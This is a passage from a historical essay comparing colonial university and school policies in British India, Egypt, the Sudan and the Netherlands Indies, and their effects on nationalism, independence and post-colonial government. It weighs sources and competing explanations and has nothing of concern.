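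Many nationalists believed that Curzon's real purpose was to control a troublesome educated class. The support of Indian scholars counts against reading the whole Act that way, and the rule against dismissing professors every summer can be explained without a political motive. But Gokhale's objections were also reasonable. Private Indian colleges found it hardest to raise the money needed to meet the conditions, and the Act gave the authorities wide discretion to decide whether a college had met them. Officials who wanted to hold back a particular college could have used these powers to do it.

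The Act did not stop the system from expanding. India had five universities in 1904, including those founded in Punjab in 1882 and Allahabad in 1887. Others opened at Benares, Mysore, Patna, Dacca and elsewhere in the two decades after the Act.

### Graduates and the independence movement

The universities had produced thousands of graduates by the time the Congress first met, in Bombay in December 1885. Educated professionals dominated its early meetings, and lawyers were the largest group. Dadabhai Naoroji, three times its president, had studied and taught at the Elphinstone Institution in Bombay, one of the colleges on Wood's list. Gokhale, president in 1905, had graduated from the same college. The best-known leaders of the next generation, Mohandas Gandhi, Jawaharlal Nehru, Vallabhbhai Patel and Muhammad Ali Jinnah, all qualified as barristers in London. A travel ban like Belgium's would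 have stopped most such students from going abroad.

The movement's origins fit Coleman and Anderson's argument quite closely. English gave a lawyer from Madras and a journalist from Lahore a common language, and both knew that Britain governed itself through an elected parliament. They also had a grievance about their careers. Indians could enter the senior civil service, but until the 1920s the entrance examination was held only in London, and the early Congress repeatedly asked for one in India as well.

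But independence came ninety years after the first universities were founded and sixty-two years after the first Congress met. For much of that time the movement's leaders wanted a larger share in British rule, with more posts and more seats on the legislative councils. The Congress adopted complete independence as its goal only in 1929. It gained a mass following after the First World War, when Gandhi brought in millions of people, most of whom had never attended college.

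Wood had hoped that educated Indians with a stake in the empire would help it last longer, and for a generation or two many of them did want to reform it rather than end it. But other things also kept Britain in India, including its army, the support of princes and landlords, and the absence of strong outside pressure to leave before the Second World War. Nobody can say how much the colleges contributed to the ninety years of British rule after 1857.

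India shows that a colonial power could let thousands of its subjects take degrees and still rule them for several decades, although British officials who later applied "the lesson of India" in Egypt and the Sudan drew a gloomier conclusion. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the universities. Indians might have waited longer for independence, or other leaders might have emerged, perhaps religious ones of the sort Wood feared in 1859.

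### Trained administrators and Partition

If the Congo's independence was so violent because it lacked trained people, India's should have gone far more smoothly. In 1947 the senior civil service had roughly a thousand members. About half were Indian, and many of these had run districts or departments for years. Below them, Indians staffed almost the whole administration, as well as the courts, hospitals and universities. Britain began giving Indians full officers' commissions during the First World War, and by 1945 the army had thousands of Indian officers.

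None of this prevented mass killing when India became independent. The Congress and Jinnah's Muslim League could not agree on a constitution, and Britain divided the country into India and Pakistan. As the new border cut through Punjab and Bengal, Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs attacked one another, with the worst of the killing in Punjab. Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to two million, far more than in the first months of Congolese independence. More than ten million people fled their homes.

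Haste made matters worse, as it did in the Congo. In February 1947 the British government promised to leave by June 1948. In early June 1947 the viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, brought the date forward to 15 August, which left about ten weeks to divide an army, a treasury and a civil service. A British lawyer, Sir Cyril Radcliffe, had around five weeks to draw the borders, and the government published them two days after independence.

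Experienced officials could do little about a dispute over which country people would live in. Some were preparing to move, and in Punjab the police split along religious lines. The politicians who failed to agree were among the best-educated people in Asia, so a lack of education at the top can't explain the failure.

In the rest of India, though, the government kept working. Ministries in Delhi stayed open, soldiers obeyed their new commanders while the army was being split in two, and the country held a general election in 1951–52. Indian officials and officers were already in place when the British left, which is probably the main reason India avoided a collapse like the Congo's.

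Pakistan provides a partial test of the idea that trained administrators make a new state more stable, because it inherited the same laws and traditions as India but only a small share of the experienced Indian officials. It had to set up a central government in Karachi almost from nothing, and its army took power in 1958, which is consistent with the idea. But Pakistan also consisted of two territories separated by about 1,600 kilometres of India, and its founder, Jinnah, died thirteen months after independence, so its later troubles could have had many other causes.

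## Egypt and the Sudan under British rule: schooling cut back, then expanded

By the early twentieth century, many British officials thought that India's colleges had turned out more graduates than the government and the professions could employ, and that the disappointed ones had become agitators. Officials applied this "lesson of India" in Africa by keeping secondary and higher education small in Egypt, which Britain occupied in 1882, and in the Sudan, which Britain and Egypt ruled jointly from 1899, although British officials made all the decisions. They changed course in the 1930s and 1940s, and by 1950 Britain was helping to pay for new university colleges in several African colonies.

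### The lesson of India

Some of the men who applied the lesson had worked in India. Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, ran the Indian government's finances before he became British consul-general in Cairo in 1883, and he dominated Egypt's government until 1907. In *Modern Egypt* (1908), Cromer wrote that "manufacturing demagogues" was already well advanced in Egypt. He called India a warning against letting the education of the upper classes run too far ahead of everyone else's. But he insisted that governments should not hold back higher education, and proposed instead to teach ordinary Egyptians enough to see through "political quackery".

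Frederick Lugard, who had served as a soldier in India and governed Nigeria until 1919, interpreted the same history differently. In 1922 he argued that Indian colleges had trained the intellect and neglected character, and that Britain's African colonies had copied them. He wanted exceptional Africans to use their abilities for their communities rather than for "the subversion of constituted authority". He proposed boarding schools well away from towns, British headmasters, school monitors, team sports, and grants that depended partly on a school's discipline. Most of these ideas came from suggestions that the government of India had sent to its provinces in 1887, and Lugard wanted every colonial director of education to have a copy of the provinces' replies.

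Both men wanted more schooling for ordinary people, so the lesson of India did not in itself require a government to limit the number of graduates. It could equally justify village schools, technical training or stricter discipline, but all of these cost money, whereas keeping the colleges small reduced spending.

### Money and politics in Cromer's Egypt

Cromer gave two main reasons for the slow growth of Egyptian education. One was the incompetence of Egyptian ministers, who had changed 29 times in 29 years. The more important reason was a shortage of money. Egypt was close to bankruptcy in 1882, and he gave priority to paying its creditors and cutting taxes.

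| Year | Government spending on education (Egyptian pounds) |
|---|---|
| 1877–78 | 29,000 a year |
| About 1880 | 70,000 |
| 1890 | 81,000 |
| 1906 | 305,000 |
| 1908 (estimate) | 450,450 |
| 1910 (budget) | 504,942 |

The last figure comes from the foreign secretary's answer to a member of parliament in Hansard's *Expenditure in Egypt*, and the others come from Cromer. The figures fit Cromer's explanation fairly well. Egypt's debt agreements had given other European powers a say in how it used its revenue, and Cromer wrote that only the Anglo-French agreement of 1904 had made it possible to raise teachers' pay. Spending then grew by almost half between 1906 and 1908.

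Education was still a much lower priority than other spending. The 1910 budget allotted £E867,006 to the war ministry and the British garrison. The reference series Country Studies describes Cromer as spending what was left after debt payments on farming, irrigation and railways, and neglecting education. In *The Egyptian Problem*, written soon after the First World War, the journalist Valentine Chirol found that Egypt devoted only 2 percent of its revenue to education, while other poor countries, such as the pre-war Balkan states, had spent 7 to 10 percent.

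Britain also spent little on Cromer's own remedy. By 1906 the village schools that the government ran or inspected had 165,000 pupils and taught no foreign languages. But Chirol reported that the state was spending barely £20,000 a year on elementary education, and that 92 percent of men and over 99 percent of women were illiterate. He called education "the worst of our failures" and said Britain had ignored the lesson of India by leaving the mass of people untaught.

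At the start of the occupation, nearly all pupils at government schools paid nothing. Within a few years most paid fees, which Cromer regarded as the best test of whether Egyptians really wanted education. Fees were a poor measure of demand among families who could not afford them. The Center for History and New Media, in its notes on *British Parliamentary Papers*, describes the fees at government schools in the European-ruled Middle East as more than most families could afford. Fees also raised money, so they fit the financial explanation as well as the political one.

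Cromer also required a diploma for entry to each higher level of school and to the civil service. Koning explains in *Some Political Effects of British Educational Policy in Egypt* that Cromer was trying to limit both enrolment and the number of applicants for government jobs. She cites some evidence, mostly from other historians, that the British deliberately kept standards low to produce dependent minor officials and prevent a nationalist intelligentsia.

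Egyptians at the time, including the religious reformer Muhammad Abduh, made the same accusation. Cromer rejected it "with equal truth and scorn", and wrote that he had hoped for better from Abduh. But in the same chapter he dismissed as absurd the idea that Egyptians could learn to run their own government within a few years. He may have sincerely believed that he was preparing them for self-government while being in no hurry to complete that preparation.

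Cromer's opposition to an Egyptian university is harder to explain by thrift. Archnet, an online library on the architecture of Muslim societies, records that he led severe British opposition to it. The university opened on 21 December 1908, the year after he left. According to EBSCO's *Cairo University Is Inaugurated*, both the government and private donors paid for it. A government short of cash had little reason to discourage donors. Archnet attributes the opposition to a fear that graduates would demand independence. Cromer's book suggests a related worry, since he thought the gap between classes in India was very dangerous, and a university would have widened the gap in Egypt. That is still a political motive, though a milder one than wanting to keep Egyptians ignorant.

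Chirol found that the university offered only a few lecture courses, that hardly anyone attended them, and that nobody recognised its diplomas. Ahmed (2020), in *Egypt's First Secular University*, recounts how the private university struggled and the state took it over in 1925.

### Students outside the government schools

Government schools could not keep up with demand. In 1916 the higher colleges, which taught subjects such as medicine, engineering and teaching, had room for only 341 of the 619 young men who qualified. Even after two new secondary schools opened in 1920, the government had only eight in the country, according to the British Library's *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt* (1923).

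Many families chose alternatives to government schools. Anyone could open a private school in Egypt, and Chirol thought many of them were squalid commercial ventures. According to a ten-year report cited by Koning, 37 percent of candidates from government schools passed the secondary examinations, compared with 15 percent from private ones. Wealthier families often chose French schools, which Koning describes as anti-British in outlook, or sent their sons to Europe.

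Belgium could largely prevent this in the Congo because it controlled both the mission schools and the route to Europe. Britain had much less control in Egypt, where treaties known as the Capitulations protected foreigners from Egyptian law. Chirol pointed out that an Egyptian could evade any licensing rule by putting a school in a foreigner's name. When Britain restricted the government schools, many students therefore continued their education outside British supervision.

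In March 1919 Egyptians rose against British rule, and students went on strike and marched in the streets. Britain sent a mission under Lord Milner to find out why. The British Library's *Report of the Special Mission to Egypt under Lord Milner* describes students who looked only to the state for jobs and thought foreigners were taking them. The mission concluded that these students had become "a ready instrument" for nationalist propaganda. The movement's leader, Saad Zaghlul, was a lawyer who had served as education minister under Cromer and been one of the university's keenest supporters. Cromer had praised his "enlightened administration" of the schools. In February 1922 Britain declared Egypt independent, though it kept its troops there.

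Koning argues that the policy backfired, because it gave students political ambitions and then left them without work. The Milner report supports her account of the students. But she accepts that modern schooling under foreign rule would probably have had political effects whatever the British did. Many of the rebels of 1919 were peasants with no schooling, some of them angry about wartime labour recruitment. Egypt's experience shows that a small system of higher education could not prevent a nationalist movement, but not that a larger one would have been safer for Britain.

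### The Sudan's schools and the revolt of 1924

In the Sudan, British officials planned a small educated class from the beginning. *Education in Colonial Sudan, 1900–1957* (Seri-Hersch, 2017) quotes the aims that James Currie, the first director of education, set out in 1901. He wanted to train artisans, to teach the mass of people the "merest elements" of how government worked, and to create a small administrative class for minor posts. Gordon College in Khartoum opened in 1902 with money from private donors in Britain and abroad. It was the country's only secondary school until the 1940s. After two years of general study, its pupils specialised in subjects such as teaching, accounting, law or engineering.

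Sudanese had better prospects in the army than Congolese had in the Force Publique. They could rise to captain in the Egyptian army, which garrisoned the Sudan. Fear of Egyptian nationalism led the British to open the Khartoum Military School in 1905 to train Sudanese officers. Leloup explains that the British wanted closer ties with these officers to counter Egyptian influence. The school took the sons of soldiers and prominent families, as well as the best sergeants, and commissioned them after two or three years.

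The plan failed in 1924. Some Sudanese wanted to join Egypt after it became independent, and in June and July a movement called the White Flag League demonstrated weekly in the capital. The authorities arrested its leader, Ali Abdel Latif, on 4 July and sentenced him to three years in prison. The demonstrations then grew, and *Transnationalism from Below after the First World War* puts the crowd on 15 August at two to three thousand. A week earlier, the military school's cadets had marched in protest. Leloup writes that all of them mutinied, while the University of Central Arkansas, in *Anglo-Egyptian Sudan (1922-1956)*, puts their number at about fifty.

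On 19 November an assassin in Cairo shot Sir Lee Stack, the British governor-general of the Sudan. Britain ordered Egyptian troops out of the country, and on 27 November several Sudanese units mutinied in Khartoum. British forces defeated them within two days. About thirty people died, half of them British soldiers, and the government later executed three of the mutiny's leaders.

The rebels were not unemployed graduates, since the Sudan had no university and the cadets had army careers ahead of them, but officials who believed in the lesson of India could still see the revolt as confirmation. British officials described the League's members as "low" clerks and contrasted them with their supposedly loyal Arab superiors. *Lost Nationalism* (2015) finds signs of a more complicated picture, including one officer's remark that education had raised "Blacks" to "unnaturally" high positions. The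 British used "Blacks" for Sudanese of southern or slave descent, so the officer was partly complaining that schooling had upset the social order.

### What the government cut

The government closed the military school in 1925, ending this form of officer training. In civilian education, it mostly held back growth. Gordon College stayed open, as did a small medical school that had started work in Khartoum in 1924. But the country still had only one secondary school, and the government increasingly subsidised Koranic schools, which mainly taught religion. It funded six in 1918 and 768 in 1930. It is unclear how far spending or enrolment beyond elementary school fell after 1924, so the evidence of deep cuts is much stronger for the army than for the schools.

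The government also turned to indirect rule through chiefs and sheikhs. This reduced its need for educated clerks and gave it local allies who had their own reasons to distrust such clerks. The change began before the revolt. The historian Martin Daly traces it to Stack's time as governor-general and gives several causes besides mistrust of educated Sudanese, including Egyptian hostility and a revival of Mahdism, the religious movement that had ruled the country before 1898. John Maffey, governor-general from 1926 to 1933, took the policy further. The biographical sketch *Sir John Loader Maffey* links this to his career in India, where he had watched nationalism grow among the educated.

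Some officials stated the political motive plainly. Seri-Hersch recounts that in the early 1930s a district commissioner told an education inspector that the country should have as few Sudanese technicians and office workers as possible, and added, "don't for God's sake, put ideas of political power into their heads". The commissioner had heard that Gordon College was teaching the French Revolution. His remark is more direct than most of the Belgian evidence, but he was a local official giving his own opinion and did not set policy. In parliament, by contrast, the junior foreign minister Anthony Eden described the schools as a way to foster "indigenous culture" and local languages, and added that Gordon College and a few smaller schools trained boys for the professions (Hansard, 1931).

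### The reforms of the 1930s

Within ten years the government was expanding the schools again. In 1934 it opened a teachers' college at Bakht er Ruda, south of Khartoum, which rewrote the elementary curriculum and produced new textbooks. That year a Khartoum magazine published an editorial called "Give Us Education", which complained that the schools trained men only for government offices that were already full.

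Egypt probably had more influence than the editorial did. A 1936 treaty allowed Egyptians to take posts in the Sudan again whenever no qualified Sudanese was available. Fear of nationalism had earlier made British officials wary of educated Sudanese, but it now gave them a reason to train more, because they thought Egyptians would bring nationalist ideas with them and qualified Sudanese could fill the posts instead.

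The government also faced other pressures to expand schooling. In 1937 it began replacing chiefs' rule with local councils, which needed educated staff. The same year, a British commission under Lord De La Warr, which was studying higher education in East Africa, also visited the Sudan and urged the government to invest far more in its schools. In 1939 the Graduates' Congress, an association of former pupils of the country's higher schools, asked for schooling for every boy and more for girls.

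After these reforms, people still cited the lesson of India, but they now used it to decide how to build a university rather than as a reason not to build one. A writer in The Spectator (1939) assured readers that the De La Warr Commission had avoided the mistakes of Lord Macaulay, who had promoted English education in India a century earlier. The writer said that East Africa would not produce "unemployable and discontented graduates", because the commission had related its plans to the number of jobs.

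### Why Britain founded universities

Africans had been asking for a university since the 1860s. The missionary college at Fourah Bay, in Sierra Leone, offered degrees through Durham University from 1876, but Britain founded nothing larger. Nwauwa, in *Britain and the politics of the establishment of universities in Africa, 1860-1948*, attributes this to indirect rule, a belief in limited government and a reluctance to spend money. Officials who governed through chiefs regarded educated Africans as rivals to the chiefs. Officials in the colonies generally resisted a university, and those in London were mostly indifferent.

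The British government changed its policy on colonial higher education between 1940 and 1948. Riots in the West Indies in the 1930s had convinced British politicians that poverty could break up the empire. They decided to spend more on economic development and welfare, which Nwauwa argues required the cooperation of a much larger educated class than the colonies had. The Colonial Office overrode the objections of its own officials in Africa. In 1945 a commission under the judge Sir Cyril Asquith recommended university colleges for the colonies, at first linked to the University of London, which would award their degrees. Three opened between 1948 and 1950, in Nigeria, the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and Uganda. In Khartoum, Gordon College merged with the medical school in 1951 to form a fourth.

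The British also had political motives for this change. Nwauwa argues in *Imperialism, academe and nationalism* (1997) that the Colonial Office had taken up the idea by 1943 as a way of "managing" African nationalism. The subtitle of his earlier *The British Establishment of Universities in Tropical Africa, 1920-1948* (1993) gives a more specific motive, calling the policy a reaction against American "radical" influence. Africans who could not take a degree at home were going to the United States. Two of them, Nnamdi Azikiwe and Kwame Nkrumah, later led Nigeria and Ghana to independence. Like the French in Hanoi, the British preferred to educate students under their own supervision rather than have them study elsewhere.

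Nwauwa's account explains the timing better than one based only on fear of radicals, since Africans had been studying in America for decades before London acted. It also suggests how restriction could end quickly once a government chose different allies. When educated Africans saw that London now needed them more than it needed the chiefs, they pressed for political power as well as universities. On this reading, the universities were part of decolonisation from the start, so they aren't clear evidence that more graduates bring independence sooner.

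### Did the cuts delay independence?

The Sudan became independent on 1 January 1956, four years before the Congo and a year before Ghana, which had a much longer history of Western schooling. Independence came this early mainly because the Sudan's joint rulers, Britain and Egypt, were rivals. Britain wanted Sudanese support against a union with Egypt, so it promised self-government and, from 1946, replaced British officials with Sudanese more quickly. In 1953 Egypt's new military government agreed to let the Sudanese decide their own future. More graduates in the 1930s would hardly have brought that agreement sooner.

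The interwar policy may have slowed organised nationalism. Fourteen years passed between the White Flag League and the founding of the Graduates' Congress in 1938, and a larger Gordon College might have produced such an organisation earlier. But the government had also jailed the League's leader, executed three leaders of the November mutiny and expelled the Egyptian troops, and these measures could account for much of the gap.

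The Sudan became independent four years before the Congo with only about twice as many students in higher education. It had 722 in 1956, while 340 Congolese were at Lovanium and foreign universities in 1960. Elementary schools in the north, where about three-quarters of the Sudan's ten million people lived, taught only about 77,000 pupils, while Congolese schools had more than 1.7 million. The bigger difference was in government jobs, because Sudanese officials had taken over about 800 posts by 1956 as part of the transfer of power. The northern administration kept working after the British left, as India's had.

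### The south and the civil war

Southerners received six of those 800 posts. Maiout (1995) observes in *The Southern Sudan under British Rule 1898-1924* that historians of the Sudan have long concentrated on the gap between north and south in administration, education and economic development. Until the 1920s the government left southern schools entirely to Christian missions because it wanted to spend as little as possible there. It then administered the south separately, partly to keep out Arabic and Islam. In 1928 a conference at Rejaf chose six local languages for the schools and ruled that schools using Arabic should write it in Roman script.

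The retreat from schooling after 1924 did not cause this gap, because southern schools gained from the change of policy. The government began giving the missions grants in 1926, and the number of boys' elementary schools in the south rose from 22 that year to 45 in 1948. By then the north had about five times as many boys in elementary school and three times as many people, so a northern boy was less than twice as likely to attend as a southern one. The gap was far wider at secondary level. The south got its first secondary school only in 1948, nearly half a century after Gordon College opened, which left almost no time to prepare southerners for senior posts by the mid-1950s.

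In August 1955, four months before independence, southern soldiers mutinied at Torit against their northern officers, and hundreds of people died. The revolt began a civil war that lasted, with interruptions, until 1972. The mutineers saw the northerners as outsiders taking over from the British. British policy contributed by leaving few southerners qualified for promotion or able to work in Arabic.

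Northern politicians made matters worse. In 1957 the new government took over the southern mission schools, matched their curriculum to the north's and put northerners in charge of them, although its education minister promised southerners in June that year that they would have careers running the system. Southerners also remembered nineteenth-century slave raids from the north, and northern parties refused their demand for a federal state. More southern secondary schools in the 1930s would have produced more candidates for those 800 posts, but northern politicians would still have controlled who got them. More schooling might not have kept the peace either, since mission-educated men, including the Catholic priest Saturnino Lohure, became leaders of the southern rebellion.

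## The Netherlands Indies: a small educated elite was allowed

The Dutch gave a small number of Indonesians the kind of education that Belgium withheld from nearly all Congolese. A child who began in a village school in the Netherlands Indies could in principle go on to a Dutch secondary school, the technical college at Bandung or a university in Europe. Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta, who declared Indonesia independent on 17 August 1945, had both reached the top of this system. Frankema's comparison of the two colonies is the closest study of the effects of this difference. He argues that under Suharto's dictatorship an educated elite helped Indonesia recover from economic disaster, while the Congo collapsed under Mobutu's.

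### The route to Bandung and Rotterdam

In 1901 the Dutch government adopted what it called the Ethical Policy, a promise to look after the welfare of people in the Indies after decades of making them grow export crops for the state. From 1907 it promoted village schools, where children spent three years learning to read, write and count in a local language. Only a minority of children completed the three years, and few of those went further.

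Separate European schools taught the curriculum of the Netherlands in Dutch, which led to better jobs. At first only the most prominent Indonesian families could send their children to them. In 1908 the government opened Dutch-language primary schools for the Chinese minority. Indonesians resented this, and in 1914 they got similar schools. "Switch schools" then taught children from the village schools in Dutch for four or five years so that they could go on to a Dutch secondary school.

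Few children got through the Dutch school system, but Frankema cites a 1926 survey showing that access extended well beyond the wealthiest families. *Becoming history* (Kelch, 2014) reports that most Indonesian pupils in the system came from families who lived on wages, often from the government.

Higher education grew out of practical needs. In 1851 the government opened a school to train medical assistants, which became a full medical school with a nine-year course in 1898. The Bandung college followed in 1920 and a law college in Batavia in 1924.

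Sukarno's father taught in a village school on Java. Sukarno spent three years in a school that used the local language, transferred to a European primary school, and in 1915 entered the highest type of Dutch secondary school. He enrolled at the college in Bandung soon after it opened and was among its first engineering graduates. Hatta finished secondary school in Batavia and left in 1921 to study economics and business in Rotterdam. During his eleven years in the Netherlands he began campaigning for mass action against Dutch rule, and the authorities detained him for it.

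In 1913 the Dutch banished one of their critics, Suwardi Surjaningrat, who had written "If I were for once to be a Dutchman". He spent his exile in the Netherlands studying the ideas of Maria Montessori and other educational reformers. Kelch considers the punishment partly counterproductive because it gave Suwardi the knowledge he later used to set up schools outside Dutch control.

Belgium could restrict education more tightly than the Netherlands because it had more people to send relative to the population of its colonies. In the late 1930s the Dutch colonies had about eight inhabitants for every person in the Netherlands, while the Belgian colonies had fewer than two for every Belgian. The Dutch therefore depended much more on local staff, some of whom needed a good education.

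### Spending on schools

From about 1920 to 1950, a smaller share of children attended primary school in the Indies than in the Congo. In 1938 the share in the Indies was about 17 percent, little more than half the Congolese rate. But Frankema estimates that the Dutch government spent about ten times as much per pupil between 1910 and 1940.

That ratio exaggerates the difference in what most pupils received. It covers only government money, and in the Congo the missions paid for most schooling. The Dutch also spent half their education budget in 1929 on European schools, which had a tenth of the pupils. *Why was the Dutch legacy so poor?* (Frankema 2014) puts spending at $34.30 per pupil in European primary schools and $5.50 in Indonesian ones. The average for the whole colony was around $10 in these decades, so an Indonesian village pupil probably received about five times as much state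 money as a Congolese pupil, rather than ten.

But Indonesians took up more and more of the expensive places. They and the Chinese began to outnumber Europeans in the Dutch secondary schools during the 1920s, and by the late 1930s they made up about three-quarters of all pupils beyond primary school.

Frankema also suggests that the Dutch schools taught more effectively, but the census figures are weak evidence for this. In 1961, 42.9 percent of Indonesians over 15 could read and write, compared with 31.3 percent of Congolese a year later. By 1961, however, Indonesia had been expanding its own schools for sixteen years. Among people who had attended primary school in the 1950s, 72.1 percent were literate, which raised the average considerably.

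The Dutch record was poor by the standards of the region. The British scholar J. S. Furnivall compiled these figures for the late 1930s, and Frankema reproduces them.

| Territory | Ruler | Pupils in recognised primary schools, as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Japan | 11.2% |
| Philippines | United States | 10.8% |
| Thailand | Independent | 9.7% |
| Malaya | Britain | 6.0% |
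| Burma | Britain | 3.9% |
| Netherlands Indies | Netherlands | 3.4% |
| Indochina | France | 2.1% |

The governments of the Indies and the Philippines raised about the same revenue per head, so lack of money cannot explain the gap between the two colonies. In 1929 the Philippine government spent nearly 20 percent of its budget on education, while the Dutch spent about 4 percent. The Americans regarded their rule as temporary and saw mass schooling as preparation for self-government, whereas the Dutch had no plan to leave and had a saying that losing the Indies would mean disaster.

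Frankema attributes the shortage of village schools largely to the Dutch commitment to religious neutrality. In 1871, during a long dispute over church schools at home, the Dutch barred state subsidies for religious schools in the Indies. Until they lifted the ban in 1895, they went without the kind of cheap partnership with missions that later filled Congolese classrooms. The ban also gave officials a respectable reason to refuse money to Islamic schools, which they suspected of breeding conspiracies against Dutch rule. Political fear therefore had some effect on basic schooling, but it played a larger part in disputes over Dutch-language education and private schools.

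### Surplus teachers and "wild schools"

In the 1920s the government worried that Indonesians wanted a Dutch education only for the jobs and status it brought. According to Kelch, officials treated such an education as an exception for non-Europeans, and distinguished families' demand for it from employers' demand for Dutch speakers. Politicians who complained of a "white-collar proletariat" were referring to the mismatch between the two.

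The Depression then created the surplus they had feared. The government began cutting its education budget in 1932, and real spending per head fell by more than half between 1933 and 1937. According to *Pergerakan PNI Baru Menentang Ordonansi Sekolah Liar Tahun 1932-1933* (Utomo and Putri, 2023), the government closed several teacher-training colleges, and many Dutch-educated Indonesian teachers could no longer find the state posts they had expected. Some went to work in unsubsidised private schools, which officials called *wilde scholen* (wild schools).

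Suwignyo (2014) argues that the slump destroyed these teachers' and students' belief that education would help them get ahead, and that activists in the wild schools helped politicise them. This fits Coleman and Anderson's argument about blocked careers unusually well, because the same people had accepted the system while it still offered them jobs.

The best-known wild schools belonged to Taman Siswa ("garden of pupils"), which Suwardi and others founded in Yogyakarta in July 1922. In 1928 he gave up his aristocratic title and took the name Ki Hadjar Dewantara. His schools refused state subsidies and taught Javanese culture as the basis for an Indonesian national identity. They also taught Dutch because their pupils would need it as long as the Dutch ruled. By 1932, according to Kompas' *Lost Traces of Ki Hadjar Dewantara and Tamansiswa* (2022), the movement had 205 branches, 650 teachers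 and about 20,000 pupils.

Officials were slow to see the Taman Siswa schools as a threat. In January 1925 the director of education noted that this more or less nationalist schooling had found hardly any imitators. Two years later another official, Charles van der Plas, reported that both Javanese princes and fierce nationalists had deep sympathy for it. In Bandung the headmaster of the Taman Siswa school was a founding member of Sukarno's party, and the government arrested some of the teachers.

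From 1 October 1932, an ordinance required anyone teaching in an unsubsidised private school to get permission from the head of the regional government. The school building also needed approval. Teachers already working had six months to apply, and offenders risked up to eight days in jail or a fine of 25 guilders.

The government had reason to check the quality of these schools. Utomo and Putri cite a Dutch newspaper report from March 1932 that counted 550 wild schools and described some as run for profit by people who had failed in other businesses. Sixteen schools in Batavia had 3,000 pupils and just over 80 teachers, 65 of them without a licence. Dewantara himself welcomed action against unprofessional schools, but he blamed the government for not providing enough places. Licensing also had a political side. According to Kelch, officials often questioned applicants about their duty to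 maintain "order and tranquillity", as well as their training and teaching methods.

Dewantara sent a telegram of protest to the governor-general, B. C. de Jonge, and called for passive resistance. Hatta's ally Sutan Sjahrir attacked the ordinance in the magazine of the new nationalist party the two men had founded in 1931, and in December 1932 Hatta spoke against it to 600 people in Sukabumi, in western Java. Rival nationalist parties formed joint committees, and Muhammadiyah, a Muslim organisation that accepted state subsidies for its schools, joined the protests.

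The government revoked the ordinance on 13 February 1933, four and a half months after it took effect. Kelch credits the decision to the Volksraad, the colony's advisory assembly, while Dwipurwoko (1994), in *Semangat Taman Siswa dan Perlawanannya terhadap Undang-Undang Sekolah Liar*, attributes it to an increasingly critical political situation. Taman Siswa kept its right to teach. The Dutch never again tried to control private schools so closely, but in 1935 they tried indirect pressure, announcing that government employees who sent their children to private schools would lose child allowances and free travel for them. One estimate put the number of unsubsidised schools by the late 1930s at 2,200, excluding Taman Siswa's. That count may not cover the same kinds of school as the 550 of 1932, but private schooling had clearly not shrunk.

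The Dutch had more success with arrests than with licences. They detained Sukarno in 1933 and Hatta in 1934, and kept both in remote exile without trial until the Japanese invasion of 1942. With its best-known opponents in exile, Dutch rule looked fairly secure in 1941. Japan brought it down, not the educated elite, but Sukarno and Hatta were ready to declare independence two days after Japan announced its surrender. Without any graduates, Indonesia might still have had a revolution in 1945, since the Japanese had given military training to large numbers of young people, but it would have had much more difficulty forming a government.

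### From colonial schools to Suharto's economists

Sukarno and Hatta were better educated than any of their Congolese counterparts, and Frankema thinks this education convinced Sukarno that a people needed schooling to govern itself. He contrasts this with the inexperience of the Congolese leaders in 1960, who agreed to dissolve a chartered company, the Comité Spécial du Katanga. This left the new state with only a minority share in Union Minière, the colony's largest mining business.

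Indonesian leaders could also draw on popular support for education. Taman Siswa and the Muslim reform movements had taught for decades that schooling was the basis of self-rule, and Dewantara became the republic's first education minister. In the Congo, religious movements such as Kimbanguism had founded no schools of their own.

After 1945, primary enrolment rose from about 20 percent to 80 percent in less than two decades. The old medical school became part of the University of Indonesia, and the Bandung college grew into a leading technical university. In Frankema's account, these institutions survived the economic chaos of Sukarno's last years and supplied trained people when Suharto, an army general, took over.

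Suharto and Mobutu make a good comparison because they had so much in common. Suharto displaced Sukarno in 1966–67 and ruled until 1998, almost the same period as Mobutu. Both men were responsible for mass murder, stole on an enormous scale, bought loyalty with public money and received Western support because they opposed communism. But Suharto gave a group of university economists the job of restoring order to the economy, and they set out to make the country self-sufficient in rice and then to build up industry. Poverty fell rapidly. Under Mobutu the state stopped providing even basic services, and school enrolment collapsed in the 1980s and 1990s.

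Frankema offers two reasons why education might account for the difference. Indonesia had the economists, managers and entrepreneurs to make a recovery plan work. It also had a larger class of intellectuals who might resist a ruler's worst decisions, whereas almost nobody in the Congo could restrain Mobutu. Mobutu distrusted intellectuals, which some biographers trace to his expulsion from secondary school for extending his holidays without permission.

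### Other explanations for Indonesia's recovery

The two rulers' own schooling explains none of this, since Suharto had no more education than Mobutu and had also served as a sergeant in a colonial army. If colonial schooling mattered, it mattered through the people who advised and served Suharto.

The history of Suharto's economists partly supports Frankema. Most of them had studied at the University of Indonesia in the 1950s and then at American universities, especially Berkeley, with Ford Foundation money. Their colonial schooling had not trained them as economists. But a graduate of the Dutch system, Sumitro Djojohadikusumo, started the profession in Indonesia. He had taken his doctorate at the Rotterdam college where Hatta had studied, and as dean he trained many of these economists and arranged for them to go abroad.

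They also had more time, since Suharto took power about twenty years after independence and Mobutu only five. By Frankema's figures, secondary enrolment was around 1 percent in both countries at independence. Two decades later it had reached 13 percent in Indonesia and 20 percent in the Congo, so the Congo's colonial past did not stop it from catching up at that level. But about 10 percent of young Indonesians continued beyond secondary school in the last quarter of the century, while the Congolese rate never passed 1.5 percent. This gap is consistent with Frankema's argument, but Mobutu ruled for most of those years, so it may equally be a result of his rule.

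Export prices are a strong rival explanation. Indonesia sold oil, whose price quadrupled in 1973–74, and Frankema himself notes that oil revenue paid for the rapid growth of Indonesian schooling from the early 1970s. The Congo depended on copper. Its price collapsed soon after oil prices rose, and no team of economists could have replaced the lost income. But copper prices do not explain everything, because Mobutu had made things much worse in 1973 by seizing foreign-owned businesses and handing them to his associates.

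Indonesians had also gained the administrative and military experience that the Congolese lacked, mostly through war and occupation rather than in Dutch schools. The Japanese interned the Dutch and moved Indonesians into many of their posts. Indonesians then spent four years running a republic and an army while fighting the Dutch, who recognised their independence only in December 1949.

Islam also complicates the comparison. Many of the leaders and teachers in Indonesia's school movements were Muslim scholars who had followers across much of the colony before the Dutch expanded their own schools. A more generous Belgian policy on universities would not have given the Congo an equivalent. Western backing explains less of the difference because both dictators had it, although from 1967 a group of Western governments and Japan lent to Indonesia every year on terms that favoured the economists'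 plans.

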